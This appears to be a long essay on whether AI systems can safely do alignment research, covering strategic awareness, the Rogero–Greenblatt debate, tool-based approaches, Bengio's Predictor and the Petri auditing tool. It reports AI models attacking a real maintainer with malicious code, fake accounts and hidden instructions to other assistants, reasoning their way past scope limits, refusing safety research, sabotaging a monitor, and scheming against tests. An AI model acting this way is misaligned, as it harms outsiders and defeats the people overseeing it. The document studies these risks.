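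Strategic awareness comes in degrees. As a rough test, Carlsmith suggests asking whether the system could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The system also has to use that knowledge in its planning. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, doesn't qualify because it models nothing beyond the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either if it isn't choosing its words to bring about some outcome.

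He sets no conditions on how the system works inside, as long as people can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner of this kind. It doesn't need long-term goals or an explicitly stored objective, and it may only be able to answer questions. He also leaves open the possibility that many simple systems could together amount to a planner, even if none of them plans on its own. That complicates the hope he expressed in 2025 that a research field can have a long-term goal without each AI in it having one, because a large organisation of narrow AIs might be strategically aware as a whole.

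Situational awareness is a narrower idea. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists it as a precondition for power-seeking and describes it as an AI knowing that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. An AI could know both without understanding what it could do with a bigger share of the world's computers. Researchers mostly measure this narrower kind in current models, so their results are only indirect evidence about the wider kind.

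Carlsmith argues that power helps with almost any objective, so an AI that understands this and whose objectives conflict with its developers' has a reason to gain power and resist correction. He contrasts such an AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

He didn't think developers were bound to build such systems. Translation and protein classification don't seem to need agentic planning or strategic awareness, and the same may be true of most valuable work. But he also saw reasons to expect both properties: they are useful, training may produce them more easily than the alternatives, and they may be a by-product of general sophistication. The sceptics' case depends on whether alignment research, unlike translation, needs these properties.

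### The dilemma

A helper without strategic awareness could write code, run experiments and sort through results, but it couldn't do the parts of alignment research that require thinking about strategy. To find out whether a successor is scheming, a researcher has to imagine what goals the successor might have, what it would gain by hiding them, and which tests it would recognise as tests. Choosing what to study requires a view about which failures would be disastrous and how soon they could happen. Anyone advising on deployment has to predict what the new system would do with its access and what competitors will do in the meantime. People would have to do all of this themselves, and it includes much of the work they find hardest.

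Suppose developers ask a helper with strategic awareness to design a test of whether a successor would switch off its own monitoring. The helper works out what the monitor records, when people read the records, and what a system with unwelcome aims could do in between. These facts also apply to the helper. If its aims differ from its developers', it is well placed to notice the difference and act on it, perhaps by leaving a gap in the test or shaping the successor to share its aims.

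The dilemma is weaker than it looks. An AI might know a great deal about strategy without using it to plan on its own behalf, and people who favour tools over autonomous researchers rely on that possibility. Developers might also split the work, as Carlsmith suggests when he puts experiments before philosophy, and make the strategic judgements themselves until late in the process. Most importantly, strategic awareness threatens the developers only if the helper's aims are wrong, since a helper with the right aims would use it to protect them.

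### An aligned helper that does not see the danger

A helper with good intentions and poor strategic judgement could fail simply by doing as it was told. *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), a forum post, raises the concern that aligned, near-human-level AIs will go on building their successors even if they can't do so safely. More competent ones might realise that they aren't good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to risk recursive self-improvement (AIs building better AIs). They might then persuade people to pause and help them organise it. The post calls this an alternative "victory condition" because nobody would first have to solve the alignment of superintelligence.

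Until then the author had hoped to make AIs better at philosophy, so that aligned AIs could guide people through the whole transition, but had come to suspect that this was too hard. Strategy has some of the same problems. High-level strategic judgements get little or no feedback from reality, and training depends on people's opinions of them. But people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is than of what good philosophy is, and there is no sharp line between strategy and the lower-level planning skills that developers already know how to train.

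The author doesn't want AIs to refuse capabilities research on their own initiative. They may not be competent enough to decide to refuse, and many people who work on AI capabilities haven't refused either. A company would also treat refusal as a fault, because the model would be disobeying its developers, and could probably train it away easily. The author hopes instead that AIs will persuade people through argument and advice.

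As the author says, teaching strategy to misaligned AIs makes everything worse, because they can use it to take over more easily. One commenter thought that a moderately misaligned AI with good strategic judgement might work out how to make its successors loyal to itself, which would be far worse than if it had failed. Another expected AIs to succeed in refusing to improve themselves only after they had taken power, because until then developers would train the objections out of them. The same commenter feared that this training might work too well and leave AIs with a lasting bias against seeing the risk.

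Greenblatt's account of deference, in which AIs decide when to advance capabilities and when to hold back, requires this kind of judgement. Developers therefore can't avoid the danger by keeping the helper strategically naive unless they make those decisions themselves. They also can't safely teach it strategy until they have good evidence about its aims. Several commenters expected strategic skill to rise with general ability whatever anyone intends, in which case developers won't be able to choose whether that evidence comes first.

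### The missing sweet spot

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Chapter 11 covers whether people could just direct an AI to solve alignment for them, according to the chapter's online companion, *An Alchemy, Not a Science*. Yudkowsky has given the same answer for years. Christiano summarizes him as confident that an AI smart enough to help with alignment will also be smart enough to be trying to kill you.

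Joe Rogero set out the reasoning in October 2025, in *Against Muddling Through*, a sequence of posts that grew out of his replies to the book's reviewers. He was answering a thought experiment of Greenblatt's about AIs that outdo the top human experts at AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other work done on a computer. His argument that no AI will be smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel has roughly these premises:

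1. An AI that can make meaningful progress on alignment has to be extremely competent. Given how fast AIs run and how many copies developers can make, that competence might by itself be enough to take over the world.
2. An AI this competent will come to understand its own motives. Its instructions will contain conflicts and ambiguities, and it can't ask a person about each one without grinding to a halt. So it has to be good at reconciling competing aims, and it will turn that skill on its own. Besides, its job is to spend years of subjective time thinking about what AIs want.
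3. What it finds will differ from what its developers want, because developers know how to train for competence and don't know how to train for goodness.
4. Weaker AIs, which might not notice any of this or be able to act on it, can't make meaningful progress on alignment.
5. If there is a level of ability between too weak and too dangerous, it is a small target. Developers can't aim at it reliably with current tools, and in a race for capability they would go straight past it.

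Rogero concludes that the convenient combination is "an unstable equilibrium at best, and an outright impossibility at worst". He adds that, at high capability, a partly aligned AI is hardly safer than an unaligned one until people have very nearly solved the whole alignment problem.

The first premise is plausible for the AIs in Greenblatt's thought experiment, and Greenblatt largely accepts it. The fourth is much less secure, because it assumes that nobody can make partial progress on alignment. A commenter who sided with Rogero better explained what his argument needs by comparing alignment to an excavation. It might be all sand, where every bucketload helps, or there might be bedrock a little way down that only a genius could break through. Nobody knows which is true. Ordinary AI labour can clear sand, but if there is bedrock, an AI has to be very capable to be of any real use, and the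 range in which it is capable enough to help but not yet dangerous shrinks or disappears.

Another reader asked about Agent-3, a fictional AI in the *AI 2027* scenario that is misaligned but doesn't work against its makers. It seemed to be what Rogero had said doesn't exist, an AI able to solve alignment but not yet dangerous. Rogero guessed that Agent-3 was meant to be too unaware of its own goals, or too incoherent, to notice that it had a reason to scheme. In the story, it makes some attempt to align its successor but fails, partly because it can't tell whether it has succeeded. So the scenario has an AI too limited to rebel, but not one that can also solve alignment.

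### The helper is supposed to be aligned

Greenblatt replied that he had never pictured an AI unaware of its own misalignment. He agreed that an AI able to do all safety research could also take over the world if it wanted to. But he was talking about an AI that doesn't want to, and he asked why Rogero assumed its goals would be bad. Rogero answered that the plan itself assumes bad goals, since anyone who could build a powerful AI without misaligned goals wouldn't need an AI to solve alignment.

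Developers might be able to align an AI that is slightly more capable than the best human experts and still have no idea how to align one that is vastly more capable. So the plan doesn't establish the third premise, which needs its own evidence.

The two men also used "aligned" differently. Rogero meant an AI that steers entirely towards human values and would still do so after any amount of reflection. He suspected that anyone who understood minds well enough to build a weak AI like that would understand most of what they needed for a superintelligence. Greenblatt's standard is much lower. His AI has to pursue its developers' intended aims robustly while it does safety research and manages the situation, including on open-ended tasks that are hard to check. It also has to accept correction and not scheme. An AI could meet this standard even if nobody would want the universe run according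 to its values.

But even this weaker standard requires what Greenblatt calls a mundane version of reflective stability, meaning that the AI remains cooperative as it learns more about its options and its own motives. He thinks this is probably hard to achieve, but that AIs are reasonably likely not to scheme by default and that further effort could substantially improve the odds. He expects scheming to be more likely at this level of ability than at lower ones.

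So Greenblatt doesn't avoid Rogero's second premise. He accepts that the helper will come to understand itself and bets that it will still cooperate. I think their real disagreement is over whether it will, which is narrower than the phrase "too dumb to rebel" suggests.

Greenblatt also rejects the fourth premise. He thinks weaker AIs could contribute a lot of labour to aligning the first AI that people defer to, even if they could never align a superintelligence. He also doubts that the work will require developers to build AIs far beyond expert level, especially if they work directly on whichever required skills lag behind.

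*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replies more generally to Yudkowsky and Soares. It accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but denies that their arguments justify a probability above 98%. Similarly, Rogero's premises give good reasons to think that developers could miss the sweet spot, but much weaker reasons to think that missing it is inevitable.

### Useful before dangerous

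Christiano replied differently in 2022, during the discussion of Leike's alignment MVP. He attributed part of Yudkowsky's confidence to a belief that AIs will start to improve themselves explosively before they become very good at other research. Christiano expected self-improvement to become critical around when AIs overtake people at AI research, and gave roughly even odds that this would happen before AIs had made progress on alignment.

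He also thought that related intuitions about useful abilities requiring dangerous ones had fared badly. Years earlier, while debating whether an AI could safely answer questions without acting on the world, Yudkowsky had suggested that understanding human language is very hard and might require the same goal-directed reasoning that makes an AI dangerous. Language models then learned to understand requests, and to predict which consequences people would care about, well before they could threaten anybody.

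This is evidence against a general rule that AIs become useful and dangerous at the same time. It is weaker evidence about alignment research, which, unlike conversation, may require the dangerous abilities. Christiano himself thought that getting an AI to reveal what it is really thinking might be very hard, and that there was a significant chance everyone would die because people failed to do it.

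Another participant in that discussion was encouraged that models were becoming useful without showing signs of deception, or even of its prerequisites, such as awareness of their own training. They guessed that this would last another five to ten years or more. Four years later, models often reason about whether they are being tested.

### What current models understand about their situation

The most detailed recent evidence comes from an accident. On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test of AI hacking ability, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment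 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted.

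Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", so it might have made an honest mistake about whether they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the scenario in simulation. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it direct questions.

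After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. Five of the six other models they tested this way also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on how the question was worded. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

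The model often had bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid justifications, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the likely motive was to finish the task, though they had little information about the model's training to test that against.

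They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. None of the others exceeded 8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did it. When models held back, Opus 5 and several others mostly said that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 may therefore have held back more because an attack was difficult than because it was unwilling to attack.

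The figures are hard to interpret because the models may have recognized that they were being tested. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real network. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Newer Anthropic models suspected a test much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment, because the newer models may just be better at noticing tests. Anthropic separately found in September 2026 that biased reasoning had declined across its production models over time and that Mythos 5 was an outlier, which gives some support to the view that alignment has improved.

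None of this shows an AI waiting for a chance to take power. In an earlier test, the institute checked whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab, and it confirmed no cases. Two of the models often refused the work, citing concerns about the direction of the research or about taking part in their own training.

The most interesting result for the dilemma is that Mythos 5 could judge an attack correctly when asked, yet ignore that judgement in the middle of a task. Rogero's second premise describes a mind that examines its aims and then acts consistently on what it finds. Mythos 5 shows that an AI can know about its situation without using that knowledge to plan, as Carlsmith's definition allows. This is little comfort to supporters of bootstrapping, because an AI that reasons its way to whatever conclusion lets it finish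 the job is a terrible choice to assess whether its successor is safe. It can get the assessment wrong even without a hidden agenda. Mythos 5's poor judgement about its situation also did not make it harmless, since it had enough tactical skill to invent people and use them to put pressure on a stranger.

### An untried method for an unknown problem

Michael Dickens's objection would hold even if strategic awareness posed no threat. He says he could give specific reasons why bootstrapping is hard but doesn't need them to know that it is a bad plan. He relies on two rules of thumb: a problem of unknown difficulty is harder than you think, and an untried technique will work less well than you think. Bootstrapping applies an untried technique to a problem of unknown difficulty, and failure could kill everyone.

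Dickens compares the companies to a space agency that wants to reach the moon before anyone has invented metalworking. The agency builds its rockets out of wood, and its engineers have no theory of what material would survive the burning fuel. But they report good progress because they used maple in 2020 and use oak today. His point is that steady improvement in today's models doesn't show that the same line of work leads to a solution.

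He considers one serious defence, that if a careful company doesn't build superintelligence this way, a rival will build it by worse methods. He thinks this is mistaken but understandable. He is angry that, as far as he knows, nobody working directly on superintelligence or its alignment has made this argument while speaking in that role. He wants every such plan to open with a warning that it is frighteningly risky, and he wants the companies to push for global regulation that would free them from having to follow it. He argues that companies make coordination harder by hiding the difficulty, and so help create the race they cite as their excuse.

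Dickens's two maxims are sensible rules for planners, and they count heavily against the claim that bootstrapping is safe. They are less useful for choosing between plans, because they also count against the alternatives. Worley's provably aligned AI and a long worldwide halt to AI development are untried too, though a failed halt might leave people no worse off than before. The argument is weaker against the early stages of bootstrapping, where AIs run experiments that people can check, than against the late stage, where people defer to AIs on questions nobody can check. Developers can practise the early stages and learn from their mistakes, but they may get only one attempt at the late stage.

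### Observations that would favour each side

The sceptics' case would be much stronger if AIs did worse at alignment research than at equally difficult capabilities work, and if the shortfall disappeared when researchers disguised the work's purpose, which would suggest deliberate withholding. It would also help their case if newer models stopped behaving well once they were convinced that nobody was testing them, or if strategic skill and attempts to evade oversight increased together from one generation to the next. The other half of the dilemma would gain support if AIs ran experiments superbly for years while people still made every important decision about what to study and came up with every new idea about how a successor might deceive.

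The case for bootstrapping would be stronger if AIs made a verifiable advance in aligning a more capable system and showed no sign of having objectives of their own. It would also help if models stayed within bounds when researchers had suppressed their suspicion of being tested. It would be even better if AIs discovered flaws in their own motives during research and reported them, since that is when Rogero expects an AI to turn against its developers. A few such reports wouldn't settle much, because an AI could confess to small flaws to hide a large one.

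The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't help either side much. Rogero's argument concerns AIs that can make real progress on alignment, and he can always say that current ones don't qualify. His position is testable only if he says in advance what would count as meaningful progress. Supporters of bootstrapping should likewise say what level of misconduct would convince them that AIs have passed the sweet spot.

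If an AI doing alignment research told its developers that it didn't know how to align the next system and that they should stop, this would be ambiguous evidence of whether it was aligned. The trustworthy policeman does this in the reply to Wentworth, and the approach in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* is meant to bring it about. But a misaligned AI might give the same advice because it wouldn't want to be replaced by a system that doesn't share its aims. Developers would have to judge the advice by whether its technical reasons held up, which they could do only if they understood the research.

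## The case for tools that strengthen human researchers

A third group of researchers wants people to keep doing alignment research themselves, and to use AI to do it faster and better. People would still choose the aims and make the judgements. If they have to understand the research to judge an AI's advice about it, doing the research is one way to keep that understanding.

### Tools and delegates

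Whether an AI is a tool or a delegate depends on the job people give it. People using a tool set the question, judge the answer and act on it, while a delegate does at least some of this for them. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model hides its failed experiments. She could have an AI pull out every passage in 5,000 transcripts where the model reports a result, then read the passages and draw her own conclusion. Or she could tell the AI to find out whether the company's models are honest and to fix any problems it finds. The same AI could do either job, but in the second case it chooses the tests, interprets the results and changes the next system.

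People who prefer tools think this division of labour avoids the strategic-awareness dilemma, because humans would do the strategic thinking themselves. The AI can know a good deal about strategy from its training text, as long as nobody relies on it to plan with that knowledge. But humans would still have to do the hardest part of the research, so the tools won't help enough unless they make people better at that part.

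In practice, this looks a lot like the first stage of bootstrapping, where agents run experiments while people choose the targets. The plans diverge later, because only bootstrappers expect to hand over more and more of the work.

In 2022, when one researcher interviewed colleagues about automating alignment research, language models could complete code and produce ideas that sounded like existing ones, but they were poor at explaining anything complicated. According to the interviewer's summary, Nate Soares thought that help with brainstorming and summarising would leave most of the difficulty unsolved. Ethan Perez wanted people to build many tools early, so that they could plug in stronger models later. The interviewer later regretted not asking for numerical estimates of how much the tools would speed up research.

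### Supervising the steps

Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant called Elicit, proposed one design in 2022. Most machine learning supervises outcomes, which means developers score the final result and adjust the whole system to improve the score. MuZero, a program that learned Go and chess without human examples, contains a network that looks like a model of the game. But training adjusts all of MuZero's parts together to win, so that network doesn't have to represent anything a person would recognise.

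Process supervision scores the steps instead. People break a long task into short pieces that make sense on their own, and train AI to do each piece the way a careful person would. Ought's example was finding out whether iron supplements would help somebody. The system clarifies the question and searches for papers. It checks whether each study was a randomised trial on similar people with an acceptable risk of bias, discards those that weren't, and summarises the rest. If no study passes, it relaxes the question and searches again. A user who doubts the answer can look at any of these steps.

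This suits alignment research because nobody can collect thousands of examples of alignment plans that worked or failed decades later. It also reduces the problem of Goodhart's law, since an AI is less likely to learn to game an outcome measure if nobody trains it on one. But it relies on the same kind of decomposition as Christiano's amplification, so it raises the same doubt about whether people can break interesting research into pieces that small.

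A more practical problem is that training a whole system end to end nearly always improves its score. Ought acknowledged that end-to-end training had beaten the structured systems first used in vision and language research. It hoped that process-based systems could protect themselves by having one component reject any change that made another component's role unclear. A critic asked why a company would install such a component when it would reduce performance, and gave a more believable reason that systems might stay modular. The maker of a robot arm might buy general-purpose vision and action modules because that is cheaper than training a new system from scratch. This would keep the boundaries between modules clear, but each module could still be impossible to understand inside.

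### Steering a simulator

Cyborgism, proposed in 2023, starts from how a language model behaves before its developers train it to be an assistant, when it has only learned to predict how a text continues. Supporters call it a simulator because it can write in almost anyone's voice and has no stable goal of its own. It loses coherence over long documents, its outputs vary widely, and a small change to the prompt can produce a completely different result.

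Developers treat these traits as faults and train them away, but cyborgists would keep them and have a person supply the missing direction. High variance helps a researcher who wants new ideas, because only the best output in a hundred matters. A model that retains nothing between prompts can also approach a problem afresh, which people find hard.

The standard example is an interface called Loom. The user writes an opening, and the model generates several continuations, each of which can branch again. The user prunes branches that go wrong, returns to earlier points and extends whatever looks promising. Only the user is meant to decide which direction the text takes. With practice, the user develops a feel for how the model will respond.

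Cyborgists also argued against building an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. To answer well, an oracle has to try to answer, keep track of a long argument and keep up with current facts. These are most of the abilities that a simulator lacks and an agent needs, so anyone who builds a good oracle has done much of the work of building an agent.

The evidence for cyborgism was mostly anecdotal, as its supporters admitted, and developers have since trained models to work alone for long stretches instead. Cyborgism's description of the risk has remained more relevant than its method. As long as a person chooses every branch, no second set of preferences can influence the research, but the research can't go faster than that person can read.

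### A predictor with no stake in the answer

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with Cohen and other colleagues, proposed the most ambitious version of the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to estimate the probability of an answer. People could use it to speed up their own science, to check the proposed actions of other AIs, or to do the research needed to build smarter AI safely, which would be bootstrapped alignment with a non-agent as the helper.

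In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) present a safety argument for the core of the system, which they call the Predictor. The argument depends on two design choices.

The first concerns the data. If someone writes that a drug works, the training data records that this person made the claim, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the drug works. Only direct measurements, proofs and computations count as observed facts. The Predictor can therefore learn to explain people's boasts, threats and lies without learning to imitate them. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a starting set of beliefs and all of the recorded evidence.

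The second is that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Developers must not choose a version because its forecasts led to good results, or feed those results back into the same training run. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. Separate code that people can audit handles any searching or acting the wider system needs to do, and a guardrail withholds any answer whose predicted risk of harm is too high.

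A Predictor counts as dangerous if it would still cause a specified serious harm from behind this guardrail. To do that, it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The argument sorts all possible Predictors into bands according to how well they score in training, and then shows that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training favours some over others, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. To use invented numbers, if one in a million Predictors in the worst band is dangerous and training raises that share at most a hundredfold, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in ten thousand.

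The inequality is simple, so the dispute is over whether *R* and *C* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because coordinated deception is a very specific pattern, and that *C* is small because training contains no signal that favours it. Training might still produce a planner inside the Predictor by accident, perhaps because planning helps it predict. They reply that such a planner would have to show up in the system's explanations or make many mutually consistent errors, which would hurt its training score. This is a reasonable argument about what training will probably do, but nobody has yet measured *R* or *C* for a capable system.

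The result covers only harms that take many coordinated errors or very large ones. This limit matters even more for alignment research, because in bootstrapping a single mistaken estimate that the next system isn't scheming could be disastrous. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, or the safety of any agent built around the Predictor. People would probably want to build such an agent, because a Predictor doesn't run experiments. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that someone could easily do this by asking the system what to do to achieve a goal and then feeding it the results of each action.

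*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, objects that a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as agents, and that the proposed method would fall short anyway. It also questions how an AI that cannot model itself could predict the world. The 2026 design partly addresses this, because its Predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers. The Predictor would therefore have a lot of information about its own influence, and safety would depend on its having no preference about how to use it.

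Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to build the system. It started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany awarded it CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists AI safety among the fields where it expects the system to help researchers. The first working products are due in 2027, so Scientist AI is still a design with no record as a research tool.

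### An auditing tool in use

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, does have a track record. It tests how a language model behaves in situations that researchers describe in ordinary language, using a "seed instruction" for each one. An AI called the auditor turns each instruction into a conversation with the model under test, playing the users and simulating the outputs of any software tools. Another AI, the judge, scores the transcript for traits such as deception, and researchers read the worst cases. The first release included results for 14 models on 111 seed instructions.

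It turned up some unexpected behaviour when researchers placed models inside fictional companies, gave them routine work and left evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Some models tried to report the company even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspected that the models were influenced more by familiar story patterns than by a consistent concern about harm.

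Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that outsiders will see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 ready-made seeds.

The table shows how the work would be divided in a hypothetical honesty test. The researcher wants to know whether a model admits that its mistake spoiled an experiment.

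| Step | What the person does | What Petri does |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Decides that hidden mistakes are worth testing for, and what counts as hiding one | Nothing |
| Set the scene | Writes a seed: the model's script overwrites half the data overnight, and it has to write the morning report | Invents the files, the colleagues and the error messages |
| Run the test | Nothing | Talks to the model, adapts to its replies, and rewinds to try other approaches |
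| Score the results | Reads the transcripts with the worst scores | Rates every transcript for deception and other traits |
| Repair the test | Rewrites the seed where the scene looks fake | Runs it again |
| Act | Decides whether to retrain, delay or release the model | Nothing |

Most of the researcher's skill goes into repairing the test. A model might report the overwritten data because it realised this was a test, or leave it out because it never noticed the problem, so its report alone doesn't show whether it is honest. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes both difficulties. The team made scenes more believable by adding background detail and having another AI reject the auditor's implausible moves, which cut how often Claude models remarked on being tested by a median of 47.3%. But some models then missed the temptations because the team had buried them among mundane details. The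 team suggests trying new seeds on older models that misbehave more readily, which helps to show whether a scene can provoke misbehaviour.

Realism is still a weakness. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how well Petri's coding audits passed for real use. Giving the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code raised the average success rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

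Petri also shows that a tool can contain an agent. The auditor makes plans and adjusts them as it goes, and it must be able to devise situations that could tempt the target model to misbehave. Petri counts as a tool here because people decide what to test and what to do about the result.

### When people become the bottleneck

The most obvious objection is that research can't move much faster than the people directing it, even with better tools. For example, Anthropic reports that a researcher can use Petri to test an idea with only minutes of hands-on work, but people still have to read the results. The tests for Petri 2.0 produced 362 transcripts for each model. If a careful reading took ten minutes, a figure invented for illustration, one person would need about 60 hours per model. Reading only the worst-scoring transcripts takes far less time, but then the researcher depends on Petri's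 judge model to pick out the ones that matter.

Supporters of tools can reply that new tools should target bottlenecks like this one. Wentworth made a similar point after the 2022 interviews. A thermometer that imitated a person touching something and reporting "quite hot" would automate a measurement but be of little use. Real thermometers are valuable because people discovered that one number predicts how a huge range of things will interact. He wanted researchers to study a bottleneck until they understood it, and only then automate it. If the bottleneck is reading transcripts, the best new tool would help people find and check the important passages.

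The reply works only if having experts choose the direction improves the research enough to justify waiting for them. This is already in doubt for some well-defined problems, where human research directions did not help automated researchers. It is more plausible for questions about what would count as safe, which have no score to improve.

Yudkowsky wants humanity to back off from building AI and instead address the human bottleneck directly, by using biological means to make people more intelligent. One critic replied that anyone who distrusts minds they can't analyse should also be nervous about people with IQs above 300 and ordinary drives for status.

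### Drifting into agents

Users have good reasons to give the AI a little more control each time. The cyborgists compared this to improving a missile. Its designer can refine the shape and the aiming system but can't predict the wind, so eventually the best improvement is to let the missile steer itself. A researcher who has approved 99 of an AI's suggestions in a row will be tempted to accept the hundredth without reading it. The record of what she approved is also ideal training data for an AI that approves suggestions in her place.

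Supporters have several answers. Ought hoped that good process-based systems would reduce the pressure for end-to-end training, and Bengio's team would keep any agency in code that people can read. The cyborgists mostly recommended vigilance, and admitted that they couldn't say precisely when a person stops being in control. None of this would hold a company back if its competitors were moving faster by delegating, so tools depend on restraint much as bootstrapping does. One advantage of tools is that a team can see the drift toward delegation by tracking which decisions people still make and noticing when the list gets shorter.

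### Helping capabilities research

Leike worried that his alignment MVP might also speed up capabilities research, and the same worry applies to tools. The cyborgists thought this was the weakest part of their plan. They hoped some tools would favour alignment, since much of alignment research was argument and much of capabilities research was trial and error. They also proposed avoiding public demonstrations, restricting access to the best tools and abandoning the project if the risk grew too large. Perez was less worried, because he thought capabilities researchers paid less attention to the alignment community than its members imagined.

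Secrecy matters much less now that general research and coding assistants are sold to everyone. People building alignment tools today are mostly deciding which specialised tools to add to those assistants. Auditing tools look like a good choice because their main output is evidence of misbehaviour. They can also speed up a model's release, since a company that can find the model's faults can fix them and sell it sooner. Even so, Anthropic could publish the code for its auditing tool Petri and still expect safety to benefit. That would have been much harder to argue for a general research assistant.

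### Trusting the tool too much

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people rely on an auditing tool's summary. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data. One of them, when asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, responded by emptying the lists of suspicious phrases the monitor searched for. The auditing tool, Petri, then audited the three saboteurs and two harmless models, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in real audits had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.

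The researcher classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% and each harmless model a probability below 50%. Petri's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had found clear evidence against the other two and usually flagged it in the individual transcripts, but that evidence disappeared when Petri combined thousands of results. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

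This is the best direct evidence that a person and a tool can do better together than the tool does alone. The test was small, with one experienced auditor, and the saboteurs weren't trained to hide. The tool would have caught all three saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones, so part of the person's advantage came from an unusually noisy comparison. Even so, a manager who read only the report would have released two of the saboteurs.

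Using several tools reduces the danger. For its January 2026 results, Anthropic used auditor models from two companies and judge models from three, which makes it less likely that one model's bias towards related models determines the results. This doesn't help if all the models miss the same problems, or if busy people stop reading transcripts because the averages have looked fine for months. A company could measure this lapse in attention by occasionally including a model known to sabotage in its routine audits, without telling the people reviewing them, and recording how often they still catch it.

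## What alignment research AI systems have done so far

With a tool such as Petri, people choose the question and decide what to do about the answer. In two studies in 2026, researchers working with Anthropic gave nearly all of the work in between to AI agents they call automated alignment researchers (AARs). An AAR proposes alignment experiments, runs them and analyses the results with little human direction. In both studies, people picked problems with a numerical score, which the agents tried to raise.

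### Weak teachers and strong students

The first study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), introduced weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a stronger model on the judgements of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. The OpenAI team, which included Leike and Sutskever, trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. To find out the best the larger model could do, they trained another copy of it on the correct answers.

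The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance between the teacher's score and this best score that the student makes up:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best score − teacher's score).

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student 75%, and the copy trained on correct answers 80%. The PGR is then 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A student that only matched its teacher would score 0.

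There is reason to hope for more than 0, because the student may already have learned from its original training text what a good answer looks like. The teacher then only has to show it which task to do. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as able as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when they also rewarded it for confident predictions. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to how developers align their models.

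Burns and colleagues also warned that their experiments might be too easy. The training text already contained plenty of human-level work on these tasks, and superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out of a model. A future model may also be very good at predicting how people think, and so learn to reproduce its supervisors' mistakes.

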